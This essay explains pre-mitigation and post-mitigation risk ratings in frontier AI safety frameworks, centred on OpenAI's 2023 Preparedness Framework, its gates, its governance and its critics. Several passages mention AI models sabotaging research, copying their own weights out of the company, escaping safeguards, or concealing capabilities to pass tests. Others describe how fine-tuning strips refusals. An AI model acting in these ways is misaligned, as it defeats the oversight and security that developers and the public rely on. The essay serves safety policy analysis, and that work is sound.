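# Pre-mitigation risk ratings in frontier AI safety frameworks: what they mean and which decisions they gate

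## What it means to rate a model before mitigations

A pre-mitigation risk rating is a judgement of how much risk an AI model would pose, or how capable it would be of causing severe harm, without its safeguards. Some developers of the most advanced models make these judgements before releasing a model, and may use them to decide how closely to guard it, whether to release it and whether to continue developing it. The ratings are part of a frontier AI safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

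### Frontier AI safety frameworks

Most frameworks consist of conditional promises, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls "nested if-then commitments". The developer promises to apply certain protections if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability in a dangerous area. Developers call that level a capability threshold. The most common areas are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. These frameworks go by several names, including responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework and frontier safety framework.

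The idea dates from 2023, and METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) is an early full statement of it. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It had helped the developer Anthropic write the first such policy, which came out a few days earlier, in September. OpenAI published its own in December.

*Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists, attributes the timing of these frameworks to regulation lagging behind the technology. The computing power used to train AI models had doubled about every six months since 2015, and nobody could say with confidence which abilities further growth would bring. The British government also asked developers about their policies before the AI safety summit it held that November. METR made a partly political argument that people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too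 early to worry could both accept a rule that halts development only when tests find danger. METR acknowledged that this argument works only if the tests are accurate, and it did not expect voluntary promises to be enough.

The Federation of American Scientists broadly welcomed the first frameworks but worried that phrases such as a "substantial" increase in risk let developers interpret the rules in their own favour, and that companies that looked careful might weaken the case for legislation. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and by December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had compared twelve of them. California has nonetheless passed a law, SB 53, that requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

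### Inherent and residual risk

A safeguard, or mitigation, is anything that lowers the risk from a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several common types: training the model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers (smaller programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), restricting who may use the model, and removing dangerous material from the training data. Security controls instead stop people from stealing or leaking the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

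Risk managers distinguished between risk before and after safeguards long before AI developers did. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *inherent risk* as the risk to an organisation "in the absence of any direct or focused actions by management" to change how severe it is, and *residual risk* as the part that remains once security measures are in place. A warehouse full of solvents has a high inherent risk of fire. Sprinklers and a ban on smoking may leave it with a low residual risk, though the solvents are still there. *Inherent and Residual Risk*, a guide for managers from the State of Tennessee, illustrates inherent risk as water above a filter and residual risk as the smaller pool below it.

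A pre-mitigation rating is a judgement of a model's inherent risk, and a post-mitigation rating is the same judgement once safeguards are in place. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual process as starting with a test of whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable for release or further training.

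The borrowed terms do not fit AI models perfectly. NIST's definition concerns risk to the organisation, whereas AI frameworks concern harm to the public. The meaning of "without safeguards" can also be unclear for a model. Classifiers are separate from the model, so a developer can switch them off and test the model without them. Filtering the training data changes what the model learns, and a developer that has filtered its data has no unfiltered version to test. The practical baseline is then the model as trained on the filtered data, without its refusals or external safeguards.

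### Why rate the unprotected model

A pre-mitigation rating applies to a version of the model that no customer will use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a developer can put the public at risk merely by holding a powerful model or using it in-house. The paper contrasts this with cars, which carmakers crash-test in the form they sell, with the seat belts in them. A car still in the factory endangers almost nobody outside.

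The clearest reason to rate a model before mitigations is that its weights could be stolen. Classifiers, usage monitoring and account checks run on the developer's own computers, so someone who copies the weights can run the model without them. The copy would keep its trained refusals, but the thief could remove them with further training, which the Frontier Model Forum reports sometimes takes only dozens of harmful examples. METR points out that taking a model offline ends misuse by customers, but the weights can still be stolen for as long as the developer keeps them. Anyone deciding how well to guard the weights therefore needs to know what a thief could do with them, and a rating that assumes working safeguards does not measure that.

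Safeguards can also fail without theft. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts that disguise a harmful request or break it into innocent-looking steps. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying abilities intact. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the refusals. Only the pre-mitigation rating distinguishes a model that can't help a would-be poisoner from one that can but is trained to refuse, since both may have the same low post-mitigation rating. A successful jailbreak makes the second model dangerous but changes little about the first.

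A further reason is that developers use new models themselves before the public can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. During such a period the public safeguards may not exist yet. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which are test models that almost never refuse a request on safety grounds, and an employee could misuse one. A model acting as an agent could also do damage without being told to, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company, and a filter on customers' requests would do little to prevent that.

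There is less public evidence on internal use than on jailbreaks. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) argued that any of the public safeguards could in principle be missing from a model used internally, and that companies have less incentive to protect the version their staff use than the one their customers use. They called their account speculative because outsiders know so little about what developers do. But the case for rating a model early requires only that the model is in use before its public safeguards are ready.

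### Capability and risk

A rating of "high" can mean at least three things, namely that the model can do something dangerous, that harm is likely, or that the harm would be severe. Safety standards define risk by the last two, the probability and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, follow that definition and call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. Older industries set limits on risk directly. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues found no clear limits of this kind among AI developers, whose thresholds described what a model could do.

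The same model can pose very different levels of risk depending on where it is deployed. A model that is very good at breaking into computer networks poses far less risk on a machine with no network connection, in a locked room where no attacker can use it, than on a public website, even though it is equally capable in both places.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with a formula from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For any one kind of attack,

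expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The risk that a model adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 200 attempts a year, that 1 in 100 succeeds, and that each success costs $10 million. Expected harm without AI is 200 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $20 million a year. If the model is open to everyone and raises the success rate to 5 in 100, expected harm rises to $100 million, so the model adds $80 million. On the isolated machine it adds nothing, because the attackers do not have it. But if there is a 2 percent chance each year that somebody steals the weights and shares them, the added harm is 2 percent of $80 million, or $1.6 million, even if the stolen model does no more damage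 than the public one would have. It might well do more, and Anterola and colleagues allow for greater harm from openly available weights than from a public service, since people can copy them, retrain them and remove the safety layers.

Capability enters the formula mainly through P, where small gains can have a large effect. An attack usually has several steps, all of which must succeed, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the steps. If each of five steps has a 50 percent chance of success, the overall chance is about 3 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, the overall chance is about 33 percent. A tester who measured only one step would see a moderate improvement and miss the tenfold rise in the chance of completing the attack.

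A pre-mitigation rating must leave out restricted access, because restricted access is itself a safeguard. The model in the locked room therefore gets a high pre-mitigation rating and, if the room is secure, a low post-mitigation one. The pre-mitigation rating is a conditional claim about how much risk there would be if people could use the model freely. This is close to a statement of capability, but risk also depends on conditions outside the company, such as how many people want to do harm, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. For example, if software makers repaired every flaw that the model could exploit, its pre-mitigation risk would fall even though its skill at finding such flaws would be unchanged.

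The choice between the two measures can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Anterola and colleagues compared developers' thresholds for cyberattacks and found one based on what the model can do and another based on additional expected harm. The same model could cross the first without crossing the second.

A good argument for measuring risk is that the public cares about it and that it allows threats as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons to be compared in a single unit. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a developer who ignores likelihood may set thresholds that are too strict, since harm may never occur if malicious people cannot access the model. But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a firm limit on risk gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits to work out where to set capability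 thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

Later work supports their caution. Anterola and colleagues describe the parameter values in their cyber model as their own illustrative assumptions, and they judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. Unsurprisingly, most frameworks use capability, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds. But a capability rating alone does not show how likely the harm is.

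### Gates

A rating matters only if a decision depends on it. A gate is a rule that forbids a step, such as release or further training, until a stated condition holds. Usually the condition is that the model is below a capability threshold, or that it is above the threshold and has adequate protections. The three decisions discussed below are how to secure the weights, whether to deploy the model, and whether to develop it further.

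METR's 2023 proposal separated the risk of misuse by users from the risk of theft, using the example of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A developer that could not reliably prevent users from getting such help would have to refrain from deploying the model, even to its own staff. A developer that could not protect the weights from theft would have to secure them as well as it could and hold off on developing further models with the same abilities until its security improved.

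Which rating should apply depends on the decision. Security has to be based on the pre-mitigation rating, since someone who steals the model can avoid most of its safeguards. Deployment can reasonably depend on the post-mitigation rating if the safeguards hold up under attack, because the public will use the model with them on. It is less clear which rating should apply to further development, which exposes no customers to the model but may produce a more dangerous one that the developer also has to store and use. OpenAI's first framework set a looser limit for further development than for deployment.

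Developers' safety frameworks include protections more often than conditions for stopping. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in 2025, all included safeguards for deployment and eleven included security for the model weights. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

Timing is especially difficult for the security gate. In METR's example, strong security has to be in place before it is safe to build the model, but a developer can only test a model that it has already at least partly trained. In its 2025 article, METR proposed forecasting abilities before training and testing early, at the latest before widespread internal use. A developer that waits to test until just before release may find that it has kept a dangerous model under ordinary security for months.

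Gates can also have exceptions. METR's original proposal allowed a developer to continue past its own limits if it believed that rivals' continued development posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was doing so and that its own work was no longer safe. The law does not specify where developers must place gates. SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act require developers to comply with the plans they publish but, as Delaney and colleagues note, set no minimum standard for those plans.

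## OpenAI's first framework and the decisions it tied to the rating, December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, called for two risk ratings of each model, one before safeguards and one after, and tied rules on security, release and further development to them. It covered only catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people.

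A new team called Preparedness worked out the framework's details over about two months. Aleksander Madry, on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk given nine days before the framework was published, Madry (2023) said that one existing team dealt with people who abused OpenAI's current products and another with future AI systems that might themselves turn against people. Preparedness would track how much harm malicious people could do with AI as it improved. Madry told Bloomberg that the guidelines formalised many processes the company already followed (*OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases*).

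### Categories and levels

OpenAI chose four risk categories to track. Cybersecurity covers the use of a model to attack computer systems, and CBRN covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Persuasion covers changing what people believe or getting them to act on their beliefs. Model autonomy covers a model's ability to act, gather resources and do AI research with little human direction. OpenAI also promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", dangers not yet on the list.

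In each category, a model could score Low, Medium, High or Critical. The cybersecurity definitions illustrate how far apart High and Critical are. They concern exploits, which are methods of attack that use a flaw in software.

A model was High in cybersecurity if it met either of two conditions:

- Equipped with tools, it could identify and develop proofs-of-concept (working demonstrations) for high-value exploits against hardened, or well-defended, targets. It had to do this without human intervention, and the work might involve new techniques.
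- Given a detailed strategy, it could carry out cyber operations involving such tasks from end to end, again without human intervention.

It was Critical if it met either of these:

- Equipped with tools and without human intervention, it could identify and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels, across all software projects". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
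- It could devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from end to end, "given only a high level desired goal".

OpenAI justified the High level by arguing that few people can produce an exploit that takes over an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything, and that a model that could do so would help attackers of many skill levels. At the Critical level, one person acting alone could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. The two levels differ mainly in how much software the model can break and whether a human has to supply the plan.

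The other categories follow the same pattern.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | An expert could develop a new kind of threat, or anyone with basic training in the field, such as an introductory biology course, could create a threat | An expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone at all could create a known one, or the model could complete the whole production cycle itself when connected to equipment |
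| Persuasion | The model's content is as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent" | The model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
| Model autonomy | The model could carry out open-ended, new machine-learning tasks that make up a significant step towards improving itself | The model could survive and replicate profitably in the wild with minimal instruction, or copy itself out of the company under current security, or do AI research entirely on its own |

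OpenAI called these risk levels, but nearly all of the definitions describe abilities, not how likely harm is or how many people it would affect. SaferAI, an organisation that sent OpenAI written feedback on the framework, asked it to connect those abilities to the likelihood and scale of harm. In one of SaferAI's example scenarios, an employee leaks a trained model and a bioterrorist uses it to kill 1 percent of the population. SaferAI suggested that OpenAI estimate the chance of a leak from the record of comparable software companies, and the rest from expert opinion and test results. It thought that even a probability range as wide as 0.1 to 1 percent would be more useful than a word like "high". OpenAI itself described its thresholds as "speculative" and expected to revise them.

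### The scorecard

OpenAI planned to record the ratings on a scorecard with a row for each category and columns for pre-mitigation and post-mitigation risk. It would run the same evaluations for both columns, but on different versions of the model. The pre-mitigation version would have no safeguards, and testers would tailor it to the relevant misuse to see the worst case they knew how to produce. They would test before, during and after training, and whenever "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms, had more than doubled.

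OpenAI would use the pre-mitigation rating to decide how much security a model needed and which safeguards to build, and the post-mitigation rating to check whether those safeguards had worked.

The framework contains a sample scorecard with invented results, and OpenAI published no real scores with it. Persuasion and model autonomy fall from Medium before safeguards to Low after them, and every other row is Low in both columns. In the persuasion row, the model without safeguards writes as persuasively as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and with them it is only as persuasive as a low-quality article. In the autonomy row, the model without safeguards can buy server space if testers give it enough supporting software, and with safeguards it fails. The scorecard also has a row for unknown unknowns, though it is hard to see how anyone could test for a danger that nobody has identified.

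The rules applied according to a model's highest rating in any category, so a model rated Low in three categories and High in the fourth counted as High.

### The three baselines

OpenAI called its gates "safety baselines". There was one for security, one for release and one for further development.

The security baseline depends on the pre-mitigation rating. If a model reaches High in any category, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the company must harden its security so that nobody can bypass the safeguards by taking the model out of the company. These protections must be in place by the time the model reaches High. Madry had explained in his talk that a model may gain abilities its makers do not notice in time, and more people will then want to steal it, so security has to improve "proactively and not as an afterthought".

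The framework is much vaguer about what hardened security involves. It lists steps that hardening "might require", including limiting access to a named group of employees, running the model only in restricted computing environments, and giving information security a higher priority. OpenAI's Security team would decide what was enough. SaferAI wanted a standard based on the type of attacker. It proposed that only a state-backed attacker should be able to steal a model rated Medium, and that not even a state spending billions should be able to steal one rated High.

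OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below. The company confirmed in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* in February 2025 that both limits still applied.

Two footnoted definitions affect what these limits cover. Deployment means releasing a technology "for external impact", which apparently excludes use by OpenAI's own staff. Development means the whole range of activities that enhance the technology, so it covers more than a single training run.

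OpenAI restated each limit as a commitment based on the pre-mitigation rating. If a model reached High before safeguards, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company would not continue with deployment until safeguards had brought the risk back to Medium or lower. If a model reached Critical before safeguards, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company would ensure that safeguards brought the risk back to High or lower by the time development reached Critical, rather than waiting until deployment.

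The two versions usually lead to the same answer. Safeguards should not make a model more dangerous, so a model rated Medium without them will meet the release limit anyway, and only a High or Critical model needs safeguards to meet it. But the longer version adds a deadline. Suppose a model still in training is rated Medium, and OpenAI forecasts that it will reach High in three months. The shorter version requires nothing yet, because the model is within the limit. Under the longer version, OpenAI has three months to prepare adequate safeguards and cannot deploy the model at that point if they are not ready.

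### What each pair of ratings allows

The baselines are easiest to follow as pairs of ratings, because a model has a rating in each column. The table applies the framework's text to the highest rating in any category.

| Pre-mitigation | Post-mitigation | Security | Release | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Medium or Low | No hardening required, unless OpenAI forecasts High | May go ahead | May go ahead |
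| High | Medium | Must be hardened | May go ahead | May go ahead |
| High | High | Must be hardened | Must wait for a score of Medium or below | May go ahead |
| Critical | Medium | Must be hardened to suit a Critical model | May go ahead | May go ahead, with evidence of alignment |
| Critical | High | Must be hardened to suit a Critical model | Must wait for a score of Medium or below | May go ahead, with evidence of alignment |
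| Critical | Critical | Must be hardened to suit a Critical model | Must wait for a score of Medium or below | Must stop, except for work that enhances safety |

The "evidence of alignment" is a separate requirement for Critical models, that they should not begin Critical-level tasks uninstructed.

No pre-mitigation rating, not even Critical, rules out release or further development by itself. Under the framework, OpenAI could sell access to a model capable of breaking into any software in the world if it judged that safeguards had reduced the risk by two levels, though safeguards may not be able to achieve that.

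OpenAI treats a High/High model as too dangerous to release to customers, but may keep it and continue improving it. Staff may also use it, because the restriction on deployment covers only external release. In *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Akash (2024) was especially worried about internal use of models rated High for autonomy, which can do original machine-learning work. If OpenAI's researchers used such a model to build its successor, Akash thought there was a substantial chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster than people can react. OpenAI had already reasoned in the framework that a High model had not shown that it could keep making improvements over time, and that limited computing power would hold it back. This is a reason to expect slower progress, but it does not explain why internal use should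 need no extra safeguards.

### Who decides

The Preparedness team would rate the models and report monthly to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership (the chief executive or a designee) and the board. The advisory group would assess the evidence and recommend what to do. Its chair would pass the case to the leadership for a final decision. The board would receive the documents automatically and could reverse the decision. The team could request a fast track for an urgent danger. OpenAI also promised safety drills at least once a year and independent audits at intervals the advisory group would set.

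The leadership appointed the members of the internal advisory group in consultation with the board, and membership rotated every year. Madry expected the group to include people from the product and research teams as well as the safety teams. When someone at the talk objected that a panel of employees would have an obvious bias, Madry agreed that groupthink was a danger and said OpenAI would also seek outside opinions.

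OpenAI added, "for the avoidance of doubt", that the leadership could make decisions without the advisory group, which had no power to "filibuster". This is sensible in an emergency, when nobody should have to wait for a committee before shutting something down, but the clause applies equally to decisions to go ahead.

It matters more because the leadership must also approve changes to the scorecard and to the framework itself, including the definitions of the levels. Unless the board intervenes, the people the gates are supposed to restrain therefore decide whether a model is High and what "High" means. In December 2023 nobody could know how readily the board would intervene, because OpenAI had just overhauled it after the attempt to remove Altman.

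### Two worked scenarios

OpenAI ended the framework with two hypothetical scenarios. In one, the Preparedness team uses its monthly report to raise a newly trained model's pre-mitigation rating for persuasion to High. The chair of the advisory group accepts the evidence, which triggers two baseline requirements. OpenAI cannot proceed with deployment until safeguards reduce the risk to Medium, and it must protect the weights from anyone likely to want them, in this case probably foreign disinformation groups.

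The Preparedness team then consults other teams and proposes safeguards. The advisory group agrees with the plan, leadership approves it, and the board does not overrule them. Further tests still show High risk without the safeguards and Medium risk with them. An outside auditor confirms the results, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", and OpenAI releases the model. Its pre-mitigation rating is still High because the underlying model is no less persuasive.

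This scenario does not quite match the security baseline, under which OpenAI had promised to harden security by the time a model reached High. Here the model is already High when its rating changes, and the security work comes afterwards. An accurate forecast would have avoided the problem, but the scenario does not include one. If the High rating surprises the testers, the model spends some time under weaker security than the framework requires.

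In the other case, the Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting models. After updating its estimates, it expects a model now in training to reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. It asks for the fast track, and the advisory group and the chief executive accept the evidence. OpenAI must then stop training that model until it has safeguards to keep the model's post-mitigation risk at High or below. It must also secure the weights against every new attacker they would attract. The team keeps testing the model every month, with and without safeguards, and concludes that the safeguards are good enough. An outside auditor checks that conclusion before the training that would take the model to Critical can begin.

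The pause comes at the right time, before the dangerous model exists. The evidence for ending it is harder to obtain, because the decision depends on how well safeguards will work on a more capable model that nobody can test yet. Testers can only measure how well safeguards work on the current model, so the auditor would be checking a prediction. Once the auditor is satisfied, OpenAI builds a model that would be rated Critical without its safeguards. The company is not allowed to release that model, but it may keep it and continue to develop it.

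The scenario also shows that a rating can go out of date while the model stays the same, because a new prompting technique can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. SaferAI thought that within a year of release people would probably have better techniques than any the testers had tried, and asked OpenAI to explain how it would deal with this. Anthropic had committed to running new tests every three months for that reason.

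### Gaps in the text

The release baseline includes a note in brackets that restricting deployment to trusted parties could be an effective mitigation. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plan to produce the post-mitigation score by running the same evaluations on a version of the model with safeguards in place. Limiting access may reduce the risk to the public, but it would not change the model's test results.

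The post-mitigation score probably combines test results with a judgement about the conditions of release. On a strict reading, restricted access could never lower a High score to Medium, and the note would be pointless. The sample scorecard gives some support to the broader reading, since its second column's heading refers to the "overall risk level after mitigations are in place". But OpenAI did not explain how far a restriction could lower the score, or how small and trustworthy the group with access had to be. It also did not settle what kind of safeguard restricted access was. In its February 2025 update, it listed access for trusted users among the measures that reduce the risk of possessing a model, not among those for deployment.

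The development baseline has an exception for "safety-enhancing development". OpenAI needs some exception, because it could not make a Critical model safer if it were forbidden to work on it. However, the framework does not define the term, and the same work can often make a model both safer and more capable. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably reduces some kinds of accident but also makes it a better assistant for a hacker. OpenAI also wrote that it would continue with work that enhances capabilities only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. This may be an extra condition on top of the score, which would make the gate stricter, or it may let the company replace the score with its own judgement.

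Only one sentence deals with what a Critical model might do on its own. OpenAI would need "dependable evidence" that the model was aligned well enough not to begin Critical-level tasks "unless explicitly instructed to do so". OpenAI did not describe this evidence or say which step it would forbid without it. The sentence offers no protection against a person who gives the instruction, so that protection depends on the safeguards against misuse. A later post on the AI Lab Watch blog, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called this sentence "the one extremely frustrating sentence on alignment".

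The Federation of American Scientists found a related problem in the autonomy category. A model qualifies as Critical if it can copy itself out of OpenAI under the security in place at the time. The development baseline would let OpenAI keep training such a model with suitable safeguards, but the model could escape those safeguards by copying itself elsewhere. The Federation thought a sounder rule would forbid training or even possessing a model that came close to this level.

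OpenAI could reasonably answer that better security would solve the problem, because a model that can no longer get out no longer meets that part of the definition. But then this supposedly pre-mitigation rating depends on one of the company's own protections, and OpenAI could lower it by improving security without changing the model.

The largest omission is a standard for how good a safeguard must be. SaferAI described what it called the naive method, in which a company sees a model cross a threshold, goes back to an earlier saved copy, changes the training data and tries again until the model passes. Changes made late in training tend to be shallow, so the dangerous ability may remain hidden in the model. Repeating the process also favours models that happen to do badly on the tests and, in the worst case, could favour one that conceals what it can do. SaferAI preferred to remove the knowledge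 from the model with specialised techniques or, better, to predict dangerous abilities early enough to build in safeguards from the start of training. It accepted that both needed more research. Akash asked only that OpenAI give examples of sufficient safeguards or state openly that it did not yet know of any.

### Zvi Mowshowitz's assessment

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, published the most detailed early review, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, and was pleasantly surprised. He liked the plan to test at every doubling of effective compute, whereas Anthropic had promised to test only at every fourfold increase, and the rule that a model's most dangerous category determines its treatment. He also approved of the separate limits for release and further training, and of the board's explicit right to overrule the leadership, which gave the board an option short of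 dismissing the chief executive.

He also saw value in the pre-mitigation column, partly because its scores give some idea of what rival developers could soon release without safeguards.

Mowshowitz's main complaint was that the thresholds for the upper levels were too high. He imagined a model that would let many people with ordinary technical skill carry out serious cyberattacks they could not manage before, as long as they helped the model along. OpenAI could release such a model because it would fall short of High, which requires the model to work without human intervention. Mowshowitz was not sure that releasing it would be responsible. He thought the Critical level for cybersecurity should refer to a majority of software projects, or even a substantial percentage, instead of all of them. He also thought High and Critical were so close in several categories that a model might move from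 one to the other very quickly.

Defenders would also get the imagined model, as he acknowledged, and could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. OpenAI had also said that the levels were provisional. Neither point really resolves his objection to the Critical threshold. A threshold that stops development has to come early enough to leave a margin for error, and a model that can break all software is well past the point where developers could safely make a mistake.

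He objected most strongly to the rule that lets OpenAI continue developing a Critical model if safeguards lower its score to High. "You do not get to count your mitigations anymore," he wrote, unless they are in force continuously. A model that can escape, or can persuade almost anyone of anything, is dangerous even during training, before anyone has added refusals or tested them. He wanted OpenAI to halt training whenever continuing might produce a Critical model.

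The framework is closer to this than Mowshowitz's summary suggests. A forecast that a model will reach Critical is enough to stop training, and the safeguards have to be ready before it reaches that level. There is also a case for letting a company proceed if it can contain the model securely, since a ban that ignored safeguards would give it little reason to develop better ones. But the safeguards would have to operate throughout training, and OpenAI would have to know in advance that they were strong enough. Refusals and filters on customers' requests would not meet these conditions. Isolating the training system might, but the framework does not require it. I think Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on this point.

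Mowshowitz also noticed that only the board could block a decision by the leadership. The Preparedness team and the advisory group could only give advice. He compared this with NASA's 1986 launch of the Challenger space shuttle despite warnings from engineers who had no veto. He wanted OpenAI to take a serious risk only if the team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board all agreed. Akash proposed something similar, with vetoes for the chair of the advisory group and the head of Preparedness. The leadership appoints the advisory group, so it could replace a chair who used the veto too often. Even so, overruling a formal veto is more conspicuous than ignoring advice, and the board would be more likely to hear about it in time.

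Finally, he worried that OpenAI might satisfy the tests without making the model safe. If Medium is 2 and High is 3 on a numerical scale, a company could adjust a model until it scored 2.9 and then release it. Using an example from the sample scorecard, he argued that a model that becomes less persuasive only because it now refuses political requests can still talk people into other things.

OpenAI promised outside audits but did not commit to publishing its scorecards, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out. Madry had said in his talk, however, that the company planned to release some version of the monthly reports. Mowshowitz concluded that the framework would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, his review of the 2025 revision, he still stood by "essentially everything" in his original analysis.

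## How a model is rated without its safeguards

To give a model a pre-mitigation rating, testers choose a version that will not refuse their questions, try to draw out everything it can do, and compare its scores with thresholds they set in advance. If the scores are inconclusive, experts may examine the model more closely. A group of people then judges which level the model has reached. Most mistakes in this process make the model look less capable than it is.

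### Choosing a version to test

The version that customers will use is poorly suited to these tests because it refuses many of the relevant questions. Testers can instead use a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. It rarely refuses, but it follows instructions badly, so it needs carefully written prompts. A helpful-only model is easier to work with because it follows instructions like a finished assistant. Testers can also fine-tune a model for misuse by training it further on tasks close to the harmful one, to make it more skilled and less likely to refuse. In 2023, OpenAI planned to test both base models and versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse.

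*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that an earlier copy of a model without safeguards may never have existed, because developers may train the model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. In that case, they have to make a helpful-only version specially for pre-mitigation tests.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it published in August 2025. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. It rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero. With mild adjustments to the training, the model could keep its scores on general benchmarks.

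A helpful-only version may still be slightly weaker than the original. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the helpful-only version did slightly worse than the original on a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, and OpenAI reported the better score.

### How refusals distort a score

The choice of version can determine whether a model exceeds a threshold. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a threshold of 50 percent. The released model refuses 70 tasks and solves 60 percent of the other 30, so it solves only 18 in total. The helpful-only version attempts all 100 and solves 60, which exceeds the threshold. Anyone who stole the released model and trained away its refusals would also have a model that exceeds the threshold.

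If testers have no helpful-only version, they can adjust the released model's score for refusals. OpenAI counts each refusal as a success on some of its biology tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, left refused questions out of the calculation when it tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In the invented example, these methods give very different scores.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
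|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as failures | 18 of 100 | 18% |
| Leave refusals out | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Count refusals as successes | 88 of 100 | 88% |
| Test the helpful-only version | 60 of 100 | 60% |

Counting refusals as successes gives an upper bound, since the model would probably have failed some of the tasks it refused. Leaving refusals out gives the right answer here only because the example assumes the refused tasks are no harder than the others. In practice, a model may refuse the most dangerous tasks, and those could well be the hardest.

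Counting refusals as successes can move a model across a threshold. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent when refusals counted as failures and 90 percent when they counted as successes. OpenAI had set the threshold at 80 percent.

### How hard testers should try

A model that is willing to answer may still perform below its best. Elicitation is the effort to get its best performance. Testers can give the model more time to reason, let it try a task repeatedly, or provide tools such as a web browser. They can also build a scaffold, which is software around the model that helps it keep track of a long task or delegate parts of the task to copies of itself. Two competent teams could get different scores from the same model, so a framework needs some standard for how much effort testers put into elicitation.

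In 2023, OpenAI's standard was the "worst known case", which meant testing fine-tuned versions regardless of who was likely to get hold of the model. Under the revised *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), testers instead estimate how much of a model's ability the expected attacker could draw out. OpenAI's threat models describe who these attackers are and how they might cause harm. Testers must use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses on the relevant tests. Whether they also fine-tune the model depends on the access the attacker would have. For example, they would fine-tune a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release.

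The 2025 standard is easier to connect to a particular danger. A customer who can only type messages into a website cannot retrain the model, so testing a version fine-tuned for misuse would overstate what that customer could do. But the result also determines how well the company guards the weights, and a thief could retrain stolen weights as freely as anyone could retrain published ones. Although OpenAI considers theft separately when it chooses security controls, its instructions for measuring capabilities do not require a second test that assumes the weights have been stolen. The 2023 standard was safer in this respect, though more expensive to meet.

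### Thresholds and judgement

OpenAI compares a model's scores on automated tests with "indicative thresholds", levels of performance that it chooses beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. It often bases these thresholds on how well human experts do. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one such test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. They then introduced errors, described the failed results, and asked what had gone wrong. Twelve experts answered one question on each of 52 procedures. OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

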